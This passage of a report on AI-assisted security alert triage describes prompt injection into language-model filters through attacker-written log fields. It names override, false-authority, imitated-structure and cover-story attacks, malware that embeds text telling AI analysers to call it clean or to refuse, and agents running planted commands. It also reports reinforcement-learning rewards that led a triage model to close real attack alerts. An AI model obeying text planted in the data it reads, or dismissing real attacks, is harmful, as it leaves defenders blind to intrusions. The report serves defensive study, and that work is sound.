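| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

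Robustness depended mostly on the choice of features. With the 40 chosen features, the ordinary models already resisted nearly every attack, and making them monotonic lowered their AUC by 16 to 21 points. With the standard features, the monotonic models were no more robust than the ordinary ones. The main reason to use a monotonic model is therefore the guarantee, which also covers attacks that nobody has tried. A SOC that can accept less certainty might do better with an ordinary model and carefully chosen features.

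Monotonic models failed on the standard features because an attacker can lower the values of some of those features by adding material. For example, adding text to a file reduces the proportion of every character that the text does not contain. Averages and proportions in network traffic have the same flaw. Regularity, the main sign of a beacon, has it too, because extra connections can make the timing irregular.

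A detector could avoid the problem by scoring the most regular series of connections it can find in the traffic. Extra connections would leave the original series in place, so they could not lower that score. But a busy laptop makes so many connections that some will form a regular series by chance, which again means more false positives.

Herzog and colleagues applied a similar idea to Android apps. An ordinary detector often adds up evidence, so enough harmless features can cancel the malicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, keeps the strongest value it finds for each internal measurement, however many other features an attacker adds. None of the simulated attacks evaded it. Without attacks, MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent for a version that lacked the monotonic constraint.

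When the attackers disguised every malicious app, the version without the constraint scored between 30.3 and 36.7 per cent, even though analysts kept labelling new examples for retraining. MalSets, the monotonic version, scored 38.4 per cent. On this measure, it was only somewhat better under this attack, despite being much worse when no apps were disguised. A SOC may still prefer it, because an average across many apps is a poor guide to the damage that one undetected intruder could do.

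A monotonic detector cannot catch some malware without also flagging harmless apps. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one plus some of its own, the detector must score it at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32 per cent of the malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3 per cent when MalSets could use every feature. More detailed evidence can therefore reduce false positives, provided that adding material cannot lower any of the values the detector measures.

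Similar models can work with host logs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a classifier for records of a program's behaviour, in which each new line can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. Malware on the laptop therefore could not lower its score by performing many harmless actions. However, a harmless program that runs for months might eventually cross the threshold because it accumulates so many lines.

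Microsoft explains that an attacker can still evade a monotonic model by removing malicious features, and the Palo Alto Networks team evaded its target by removing parts of the header. If a designer treated the absence of those parts as suspicious, an attacker could lower the score by adding them. It is safer to leave out of the score anything that malware can freely add or remove.

The guarantee doesn't cover poisoning either, as Herzog and colleagues acknowledge. A clean-label attack, for instance, could make a monotonic model give suspicious features little or no weight.

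## Misleading text in logs that a language model reads

A false-positive filter built on a language model reads the words in an alert as well as the numbers, and an intruder may have written some of those words. Anyone who can reach a web server, DNS server or login service can put text into its logs. When a program requests a web page, it sends the page's address and a user agent, a short text that names the program. The web server logs both, even if the request is an attack, because investigators may need them later. DNS servers log the names that machines look up, and login services log the usernames that people try, including ones that don't exist.

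The filter then passes this text to the model in the same input as the SOC's own instructions. Suppose the filter adds recent log entries to the alert about the laptop and asks the model whether the alert is a false alarm. If one of those entries contains an instruction addressed to the model, the model may follow it.

A beacon gives the intruder fewer places to put text that will be logged than an ordinary web request does. If the connection is encrypted, a network sensor usually can't see the web address or user agent. But the sensor can still record the domain name the malware looks up, and security software on the laptop records file names and command lines, which the malware also chooses.

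### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for decades. It occurs when a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

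Language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A model processes its whole input as one sequence of text fragments and predicts the next fragment. Developers can label part of the sequence as data, but the model processes the label as text too. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

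He recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. In a SOC, the relevant privilege is the power to close alerts. The risk never reaches zero, for the reasons he gives, but its size depends on the model and the attack.

### Forty-eight tests on one model

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text changed a model's account of an attack. They generated synthetic log entries for several kinds of attack, including password guessing and DNS tunnelling, which hides data inside DNS lookups. They added text to one attacker-controlled field of each malicious entry. The simulated attacker had no account and did not know the SOC's prompt. The model, gpt-4o-mini, labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

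The planted text took four forms:

- An *override* commands the model to disregard its instructions.
- A *false claim of authority* poses as a note from the SOC's own staff.
- *Imitated structure* makes it look as if the log entry has ended and a verdict follows.
- A *disguised command* looks like encoded data.

The researchers tried each form against four set-ups. The first was a plain prompt. The second marked the fields by wrapping each one in tags and telling the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third used the same marking and added a keyword filter. The fourth used the marking with fixed outputs, which limited the answer to a few prepared options. The forms, set-ups and three tasks combined to make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs.

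Overrides never led the model to label a malicious log benign. False claims of authority did so for 68 per cent of the logs under the plain prompt and 15 per cent with marked fields. The rate rose to 33 per cent when fixed outputs were added to the marked fields. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two answers pushed more doubtful cases towards "benign". This explanation is uncertain because the labels they list for the fixed outputs also include "suspicious".

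The paper gives no results for malicious logs without planted text, but the logs with the disguised command are nearly as good a control. That command did not mislead the model in any condition, so the model could recognise these attacks when the planted text had no effect on it.

Summaries were easier to spoil. Under the plain prompt, imitated structure succeeded 96 per cent of the time, which means that the summary left out the attack, played it down or reached a benign conclusion. According to the results, none of these summaries explicitly labelled the log benign, so software that checked for that label would have missed them all. (The one summary that the paper quotes does call its log benign, which is hard to reconcile with that zero.)

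Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with the plain prompt to 11.8 per cent with fixed outputs. But the average includes two attacks that rarely or never worked, and an attacker can choose a better one. The last three columns show the most successful attack on each task:

| Defence | Average success | Labels: best attack | Summaries: best attack | Recommendations: best attack |
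|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and fixed outputs | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed outputs had the lowest average, but against the best attack they were no better overall than the keyword filter. For labels alone, marking the fields and adding no other defence gave the lowest figure. The main rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

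These rates are for separate log entries, but repeated alerts would give a SOC little extra protection here. The beacon's alerts could all contain the same planted text and would then probably all get the same verdict, so a 15 per cent success rate could mean a nearly 15 per cent chance that the SOC misses the whole attack.

The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for a current filter. The model is small and dates from 2024, and real logs contain cut-off fields and formatting quirks that could help or hinder an attacker. Such results can also become outdated quickly. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang based on earlier research predicted that overrides would succeed 92 per cent of the time in a case where the real model never followed them. A SOC should therefore repeat such tests with its own prompt and logs whenever it changes the model.

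### Results from other models

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three production models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks aimed to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average across the models, and up to 88.2 per cent. These overall figures combine all four goals, so they do not show how often attacks succeeded at concealment, the goal that matters most here.

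The difference between 83.4 per cent and the 26.6 per cent average on gpt-4o-mini may be smaller than it looks, because the average includes the attacks that failed. The best attacks on gpt-4o-mini succeeded 68 per cent of the time on labels and 96 per cent on summaries.

Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking each entry separately would detect only harmless fragments. The model received the entries together, and this attack succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4 per cent, but 8.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

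Models differ widely in how often they run commands planted in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that read cloud logs and could run commands to fix problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2 per cent of trials. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44 per cent of trials with harmless logs, so part of the problem was a general tendency to act on whatever it read in a log.

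In Shah's tests, GPT-4o resisted an obvious attack in all five trials but followed a less obvious one, which looked like the company's routine repair instructions, in all five. Although Shah measured commands rather than closed alerts, the result suggests that testing a filter only with crude examples could miss attacks that would succeed.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* ran a narrower test of whether five small open models would repeat a planted contact address when they summarised logs. The models repeated it in 362 of 2,250 runs. The rate was 60.4 per cent with ten logs, one of them poisoned, and zero with fifty logs, even though the poisoned log still reached the model every time. In some other tests, the system's search step never selected the poisoned log, so a rate of zero there is not evidence of how the model would respond to it.

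Repeating an address is different from closing an alert. In one published example, the summary included the attacker's address but described the event as a critical anomaly. The result for small batches is still relevant to a SOC, because an analyst investigating one laptop may well narrow the search to a handful of log entries.

### Malware that tries to stop the analysis

An attacker may also benefit if the model reaches no conclusion. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists this denial of analysis among the realistic effects of planted text, along with suppressed detections, decoy investigations and tool calls directed by the attacker. The poster's abstract gives no success rates for these effects.

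Malware authors have tried both approaches, but their known targets are tools that analyse malicious files, not filters that read a SOC's alerts. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows prototype named Skynet, which somebody uploaded to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal in early June 2025. It contained an override instruction for an AI model to report that it had found no malware. The researchers tried the instruction on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed it. The program seemed half-finished, and Check Point Research could only speculate about why its author had included the instruction.

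A more elaborate attempt appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a working macOS backdoor that receives its C2 commands through the messaging service Telegram and contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and repeated failures. The messages imitate the format that an AI triage tool might use for its own prompts, apparently to make the tool abandon or cut short its analysis. SentinelLABS links the malware to North Korean activity with high confidence, but reports no test of whether the messages work.

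In the same month, the security company Socket found a group of malicious Python packages called Hades. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) says that one of the files opens with text telling a language model to classify the package as clean. A passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* says that the text also includes material about nuclear and biological weapons, chosen to trigger a model's safety policies. A model that refuses to discuss this material may stop before it reaches the malicious code.

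There is some second-hand evidence that this worked. Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, says that a Claude model stopped its analysis when Socket tested the file. Researchers quoted in SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* point out that conventional detection rules still work on the malware, and that the trick mainly threatens naive systems that consult a language model first.

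Defenders who used the same idea have produced better evidence about refusals. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes tests by the company Tracebit, which hid text on sensitive topics in decoy credentials for AI attack agents to find. The agents used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They achieved at least one goal in 91 per cent of runs without the text and 15 per cent with it. A triage model might refuse less often because its task is defensive, but the tests show that a short text can halt recent models.

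Zscaler ThreatLabz advises that a scanner should escalate a file if the model refuses to analyse it. A false-positive filter should likewise leave an alert open if the model refuses, times out or returns an answer in the wrong format. An attacker could exploit this rule to create extra work for analysts, but it would be a poor way to hide a beacon because the alerts would stay open.

### Marking and filtering what the model reads

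Field marking takes little effort and is worth using, but how much it helps depends on the attack. On gpt-4o-mini, it cut the success of false authority against labelling by more than three-quarters. It made almost no difference to imitated structure when the model labelled logs or recommended responses, and such text still spoiled 75 per cent of summaries. This is to be expected, because the attack imitates the kind of boundary that the tags are supposed to provide. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping the contents of each field, which means rewriting any characters that could form a tag. Escaping would stop an attacker from closing a field early, but it wouldn't stop a sentence that claims to come from the SOC's manager, because such a sentence doesn't need those characters.

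Filters that look for suspicious text can miss attacks surrounded by log formatting. Shah ran 32 attacks past several commercial and open-source filters. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and Amazon's did not inspect this kind of input. All of the filters detected the same attacks when he removed the log formatting. David C warns against blocking known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

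Filters of this kind may also miss a false explanation, because it contains no instruction for them to detect. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked AI agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. They planted plausible but false explanations of an error, together with a harmful fix. The agents adopted the fix in 90 per cent of 180 trials, and the planted text consistently got past three detectors designed for prompt injection. Ordinary override text never worked, and the agents recognised it as malicious in more than half of the trials.

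The same researchers also tested a defence that removes the attacker's words altogether. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent goes into service, software sends a unique marker through every public entry point of the application.
2. The software searches the logs for the marker to find out which fields an outsider can write.
3. It creates a template for each type of log entry that contains such a field.
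4. When the agent later requests logs, the software replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders. The same text always gets the same placeholder.

None of the original attacks succeeded against this defence, and Pasquini and colleagues found no practical loss in the agents' ability to diagnose faults. However, if the first step misses a field that an attacker can write to, that field stays exposed. The three test applications needed 12, 84 and 132 templates, and somebody would have to check them again after each software update.

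A SOC would lose more evidence than an IT help desk if it removed visitors' text from its logs. An agent that diagnoses faults rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but in an attack on a website, the visitor's text is often evidence of the attack. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work against SOC agents, but leave that question to future research.

Placeholders seem better suited to beacons. If the software replaces the domain that the laptop contacts with "Domain-12" in every entry, the model can still detect that the laptop contacts it every five minutes and that no other machine does. The model loses access to the domain's registration date and to whether the name looks machine-generated, but ordinary software could work out both and pass them to the model as numbers. The setup phase would also have to cover the laptop's own logs, because malware can write to fields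 there that outside visitors can't reach.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

None of these input defences is complete, so a SOC also has to limit the damage from a wrong answer. David C therefore recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and also suggests logging the model's full input and output because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack.

Restricting a model to a few prepared answers prevents it from passing an attacker's contact address on to an analyst. The model can still choose the wrong answer, as gpt-4o-mini did for up to a third of the labels.

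Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support any benign judgement. They did not test this, but ordinary software could then check the citations. If the model calls the laptop's beacon harmless and cites only the user agent, the software can reject the verdict because the malware wrote that field. If the model cites the IT department's list of approved programs, the software can check whether the program is on the list. The check would be weaker against a beacon whose traffic really resembles an updater's, because the model could cite accurate timing and volume data and still be wrong.

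Emerging Evaluations Project cites guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, on a stricter design in which a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and a more privileged model controls the tools. If the quarantined model passes on a free-text summary, the summary may contain the attacker's instruction. Limiting its output to fixed fields, such as the type of program or the number of failed logins, leaves far less room for an instruction, although the values may still be wrong.

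A language model that reads logs should also have no tools for changing anything, because instructions don't always stop it from making changes. When Shah told the agents to investigate but not to execute any fixes, most models ran almost none of the planted commands, but Llama still ran them in 30 per cent of trials. An agent without such tools can't run them at all. Recognising the attack is a poor substitute for this restriction. When allowed to make fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack in 72 per cent of trials but ran some other dangerous command in 19 per cent.

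A triage model without tools can still do harm if other software automatically closes alerts based on its verdict. David C quotes a rule that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger on the internet is not allowed to close a SOC's alerts, so under this rule a model that has just read the stranger's text would not be allowed to close them either.

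If a SOC applied the rule literally, the filter could close very few alerts, because most contain some text that an attacker could have written. A more practical version would let the model freely raise an alert's priority or add notes, but close an alert only if a policy outside the model permits it.

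## A simulated pipeline that counts the attacks its filter loses

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a November 2026 preprint by Jérémy Canale, tests a closing policy in a simulated company. The policy is a set of fixed rules, outside the language model, that determine which alerts the model may close. Canale generated the attacks himself, so he could follow each one from its first log entry to the analysts' queue and count how many were lost when the model closed alerts.

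### The simulated company

Canale modelled the company on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 computers, and 23 internal services that run on 166 machines in two clusters. Its 35 kinds of logs together record about 415,000 events a day. The entries identify the person, device or service involved, so a detector can link events from different systems.

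The 26 types of attack fall into three groups. Some misuse a person's account, for example by signing in from an unknown device or by using emergency access when there is no emergency. Others misuse the identity of a service or machine, for example when a service suddenly reads far more data than usual. The rest are suspicious actions by running programs, such as a server process opening a command shell. The simulator also produces legitimate work that resembles the attacks, including nightly backups, new software launches and engineers dealing with a real incident.

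Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before he tuned the detection rules and the other ten afterwards. The later ten show how well the pipeline handles attacks it was not tuned for.

### From log entries to a closed alert

The pipeline has three stages. In the first, detectors read the logs and produce signals, which are scored hints that something may be wrong. Some detectors are hand-written rules, and others learn what is normal for each person, device or service.

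The second stage, fusion, adds up the signals about each identity. A signal with score *s*, from a rule that fires *f* times a day, gets the weight

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

and raises the identity's risk *r* as follows:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose the infected laptop contacts a server that no other machine uses and runs a program that nobody in the company has run before. Both signals score 0.8 and each rule fires four times a day, so each signal has a weight of 0.57. The first raises the laptop's risk from 0 to 0.57, and the second raises it to 0.82. Fusion issues an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, if two different signals contributed or one of them has a weight of at least 0.5. The risk halves every six hours if nothing new happens.

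If the same two rules fired 100 times a day, each signal would weigh only 0.07 and the laptop's risk would stay at 0.14. This discount for common signals keeps false positives down, but it also makes attacks harder to detect among common events. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, fusion detected only 5 per cent of attacks with new malicious programs, down from 70 per cent. An intruder could in principle exploit the discount by setting off a rule repeatedly, as with Carbon Filter's frequency score.

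In the version that Canale recommends, fusion also spreads risk between linked identities. A signal about the laptop raises the risk of the owner's account by 40 per cent of the signal's weight. Identities with more than 150 links do not pass risk on, because a shared service would otherwise connect almost everyone.

In the third stage, a language model triages the alerts. It receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and lists the events it relied on. In the basic version, a benign verdict closes the alert if the confidence is at least 0.7.

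### What the pipeline does with a beacon

One of the ten later attack types is beaconing, in which a laptop contacts an outside server at regular intervals. A sequence model, which learns which events usually follow one another and flags unexpected ones, was almost the only detector that found it. The model found 73 to 93 per cent of cases for beaconing and two other attack types. It does not process time, so it cannot have recognised the regular interval. Canale concludes that it reacted to an unusual succession of events, and notes that he built no detector for regular timing.

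The sequence model also raised about 14,000 false positives a day. When he fed its signals unchanged into graph fusion, the pipeline produced 1,425 false positives a day before triage, so he left the sequence model out of the recommended design. That design would usually raise no alert for the laptop's beacon, so a filter would have nothing to close.

The study therefore provides little evidence about how a language model judges beacon alerts. In the worlds used to train and test the model, only four of the ten later attack types produced alerts that reached it, and beaconing was not one of them. A world is one simulated period with its own people, machines and attacks. The losses described below involve other attacks, so they apply to C2 only to the extent that a model makes similar mistakes with similar evidence.

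### Why closed alerts are the wrong thing to count

In the main test of triage, 73 attacks began during the day and a half that counted towards the score. Fusion detected 39 of them. It raised 65 correct alerts, and in 59 of these the model received at least one event from an attack. Canale compared Gemini 4 with a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite:

| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost |
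|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that can search the logs | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

The models reduced false positives, which a SOC might well count as a success, but they also lost between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. Fusion had raised fewer than two correct alerts per detected attack, so wrongly closing one or two alerts was often enough to lose the attack.

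The number of wrongly closed alerts is a poor guide to the number of attacks lost. Gemini 4 closed 21 attack alerts when it judged every alert and 22 when severe signals bypassed it, yet it lost three fewer attacks in the second case because more attacks still had another alert open. The limits on flash-lite nearly halved the number of attack alerts it closed, from 31 to 17, but saved only six of the 17 lost attacks.

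Counting lost attacks can still overstate the filter's performance, because an attack counts as kept as long as one alert about it stays open, even if a tired analyst would soon close that alert.

Hardly any of these losses were due to manipulation. In the simulated logs, a tenth of the fields that an attacker could write contained instruction-like text. Separate tests compared the same attacks with and without such text. Even when the text filled every such field in the attacks' own events, flash-lite closed only one extra case because of it, and Gemini 4 closed no extra cases.

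The models cited only events they had received, and on real attacks, 56 to 68 per cent of the cited events belonged to the attack. The models had mostly found the relevant events but misclassified them, so checking only that the cited events exist would not have prevented the losses.

### An attacker who retries cover stories

Canale then tested an adaptive attacker, a language model that wrote a cover story into fields the intruder would control, such as the path of the intruder's program or the stated reason for an access request. The model received only the verdict, and if the case stayed open, it tried another story. It had eight attempts against flash-lite but four against Gemini 4, because of cost.

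| Model under attack | Cases | Closed without a cover story | Others closed at the first attempt | Others closed within four | Others closed within eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 46 | 19 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 28 | 4 | 17% | 17% | – |

By the eighth attempt, flash-lite had closed 34 of the 46 cases, including those it closed without any help. When closure required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk below 0.9, the attacker's success rate fell from 56 to 30 per cent. Against Gemini 4 it fell from 17 to 8 per cent, or from four cases to two. So few cases make that result uncertain, especially as Gemini 4 does not always give the same answer to the same input.

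The instructions told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. A model that follows this rule still has to decide whether a cover story is true. Ordinary software is better suited to checking claims about approvals or support tickets, because it can look them up in the company's records.

The first-attempt figures are probably closer to what a real intruder could achieve, since a SOC does not tell outsiders which alerts it closed. A bad story can also backfire, as more than 80 per cent of the attempts against each model led it to classify the case as malicious.

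An intruder could, however, practise on a publicly available model. Canale took the stories written against the two Gemini models and replayed them to a small model he had trained. Without a story, the small model closed five of 34 attack cases. It closed 11 when the attacker could choose the best transferred story for each case. That choice again requires seeing the verdicts, so an intruder who had to commit to a single story would do less well.

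### A reward that makes closing attractive

The small model was a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters, the same size as in the experiment with Alice's alerts. Canale first trained it on alerts with the correct answers, which is called supervised training. He then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each alert and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The simulator knows which alerts concern attacks, so software can calculate the reward without a human judge:

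| Model's verdict | Reward if the alert is about an attack | Reward if it is a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

The model also gained or lost smaller amounts for the events it cited, which the following calculation leaves out. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is about an attack. The expected reward for closing it is

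(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

and the expected reward for sending it to review is

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 0.5 = 0.5*p*.

Closing therefore has a higher expected value than review when 1 − 2*p* is greater than 0.5*p*, which is when *p* is below 0.4. Calling the alert malicious is best only when *p* is above 0.5, so review is best only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5.

Few SOCs would choose a threshold of 0.4 on purpose. In the cost formula for escalating alerts, it means a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. An alert with a 35 per cent chance of being a real intrusion deserves an analyst's attention, but under this reward, closing it scores higher on average.

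The training alerts may have hidden this problem, because 57 per cent of them concerned attacks. In a SOC where fewer than 1 per cent of alerts do, a model that correctly estimated each alert's chance of being an attack could score close to the maximum by closing nearly every alert.

To see how training affected unfamiliar attacks, Canale trained the model without the ten later attack types and then tested it on alerts about them. He ran reinforcement learning six times from the same supervised model, with some variations:

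| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% |
| Run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the supervised model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
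| Run 2 with −5 for closing an attack | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Run 3 with −5 for closing an attack | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% |

All six runs closed more attack alerts than the supervised model they started from, and the increase was usually larger for unseen attack types. A second supervised pass reduced the number of attack alerts closed, while the model still closed about 89 per cent of the false positives, almost as many as before.

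The reward is a probable cause, but Canale calls this explanation a hypothesis. The trained models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so he could not check whether they closed alerts with a *p* below 0.4. A penalty of −5 should have lowered that threshold to about 0.15. The penalty reduced wrong closures of unseen types in one run but slightly increased them in the other.

The training method may be part of the reason. It compares each of the model's eight answers to an alert only with the other seven, then rescales the differences. If seven answers say "needs review" and one says "benign", the "benign" answer gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is −1 or −5. The larger penalty makes a difference only when the eight answers earn at least three different rewards.

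There are other reasons for caution. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 training alerts in each run produced answers that differed in reward, so each run learned from very few alerts. In an earlier experiment that included all the attack types in training, reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27 to 16 per cent, but that experiment was run only once. The unseen types were also less varied than they sound, since 56 of the 83 alerts about them concerned emergency access without an incident. Those 56 account for most of the wrong closures.

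Even so, the result is a good reason to test a triage model on attack types left out of its training, and to train it several times before trusting the outcome. Commercial filters use similar methods; CrowdStrike, for example, has described training its triage model with rewards for correct verdicts. A SOC that buys a model trained this way should ask how the reward for closing a real attack compares with the reward for sending a false alarm to review.

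### A policy that decides before the model does

Canale's recommended pipeline gives the model less to decide:

1. A severe signal from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day goes straight to an analyst.
2. Fusion turns the signals into alerts, and any alert with a risk of at least 0.9 goes to an analyst without passing through the model.
3. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by calling it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9.

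With two signals, the laptop in the example had a risk of 0.82, so its alert would go to the model. A third signal of the same weight would raise the risk to 0.92, and the alert would then go to an analyst regardless of any cover story.

Over three simulated worlds, the detectors and fusion found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached an analyst whatever the model said, and the other 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and reduced the false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The choice of model mattered a great deal for those 25:

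| Model at the end of the pipeline | False positives a day | Attacks lost, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, supervised, one pass | 2.2 | 15 |
| Small model, supervised, then reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, supervised, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

The confidence limit was useless for the small models because they always stated a confidence of 0.9, the value in every one of their training examples. Only the risk-based rules guarded against these models dismissing attacks. Canale suggests calculating confidence from something other than the model's text, such as the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but he did not test this.

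The limits did help with Gemini 4. Applied to the same recorded answers, they kept four attacks from being dismissed but added 2.5 false positives a day. How the pipeline prepared the alerts had a larger effect. In one world, 37 per cent of all attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 triaged alerts from the simpler fusion method, and 67 per cent did when tuned rules and linked identities produced the alerts. The number of false positives was the same.

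Linked identities help because they spread each attack over several alerts. In these three worlds, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every attack behind them still had another alert open. This protection creates more work for analysts. If all the alerts about one identity within 24 hours count as one file, the recommended pipeline opens 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 when fusion treats each identity separately.

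Losing none of 25 attacks is encouraging, but the sample is too small to give a precise loss rate. If the attacks were independent, a true loss rate as high as 11 per cent would still produce that result one time in twenty. When Canale generated three new worlds after fixing the design, the model lost four of the 128 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. He concludes that the perfect score reflected the first three worlds rather than the pipeline.

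Over all six worlds, Gemini 4 lost four of 255 detected attacks, or 1.6 per cent. Without the policy and the linked identities, it had lost 12 of 39. This is the study's strongest result for a defender, because the model is the same and the difference comes from the design around it.

Against the full pipeline, the adaptive attacker had four rounds and succeeded on none of its seven targets. Success required closing every alert about an attack. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model contained a field that the attacker could write, and one of these was excluded because it was closed without any cover story when Canale scored it again. In two of the remaining seven, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert stayed open. With so few targets, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as one in three.

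The policy also leaves an intruder an obvious way to reach the model. If their activity produces only one or two moderate signals, the risk stays below 0.9 and the model decides. A quiet beacon with no other suspicious activity would stay below that threshold. It may well raise only one alert, so if the model dismissed it, defenders would have no second alert to investigate.

### Attacks that nobody had tuned the rules for

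The pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks (88 per cent) of the types that Canale had in view when he tuned the rules, and 14 of 81 attacks (17 per cent) of the ten later types. The rates were similar in the fresh worlds, at 84 and 19 per cent.

In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 lost none of these attacks, so the filter was not the cause. The other 67 attacks of the later types never produced an alert. A report that counts lost attacks therefore also needs to give the share of attacks detected. Otherwise, a pipeline can look safe because it detects few attacks that the filter could lose.

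The pipeline missed three of the later attack types because they copy large amounts of data in ways that show up in only one log, and no detector measured those volumes. After he added baselines for the amount of data normally read at each hour of the day, detection over all attack types rose from 61 to 69 per cent, with slightly fewer false positives. But he wrote those baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so the improvement doesn't show how well the pipeline would detect an unfamiliar attack. Beaconing similarly needs a detector that measures timing, such as RITA.

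### What the simulator leaves out

Canale alone designed the simulated company, the attacks, the detectors and the scoring. If he overlooked something about how intruders behave, it is probably missing from both the attacks and the tests. He has published the code and result files, so others can check the calculations and try different assumptions.

The simulated company also has better logs than most real ones. Every system records its activity, and complete tables link each device to its owner and each program to its source. When he withheld the list of devices, the simpler fusion method's false positives rose by 64 per cent. He therefore regards the positive results as best cases.

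Results on real data were much worse. He ran the detectors on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include 169 staged attacks. With false positives limited to 100 a day, only one alert found any of the attacks. It covered 19 of them and came from fusion with an extra detector that the recommended design leaves out. The records come from a single type of log, so there was little for fusion to combine, but many organisations have gaps in their logs too.

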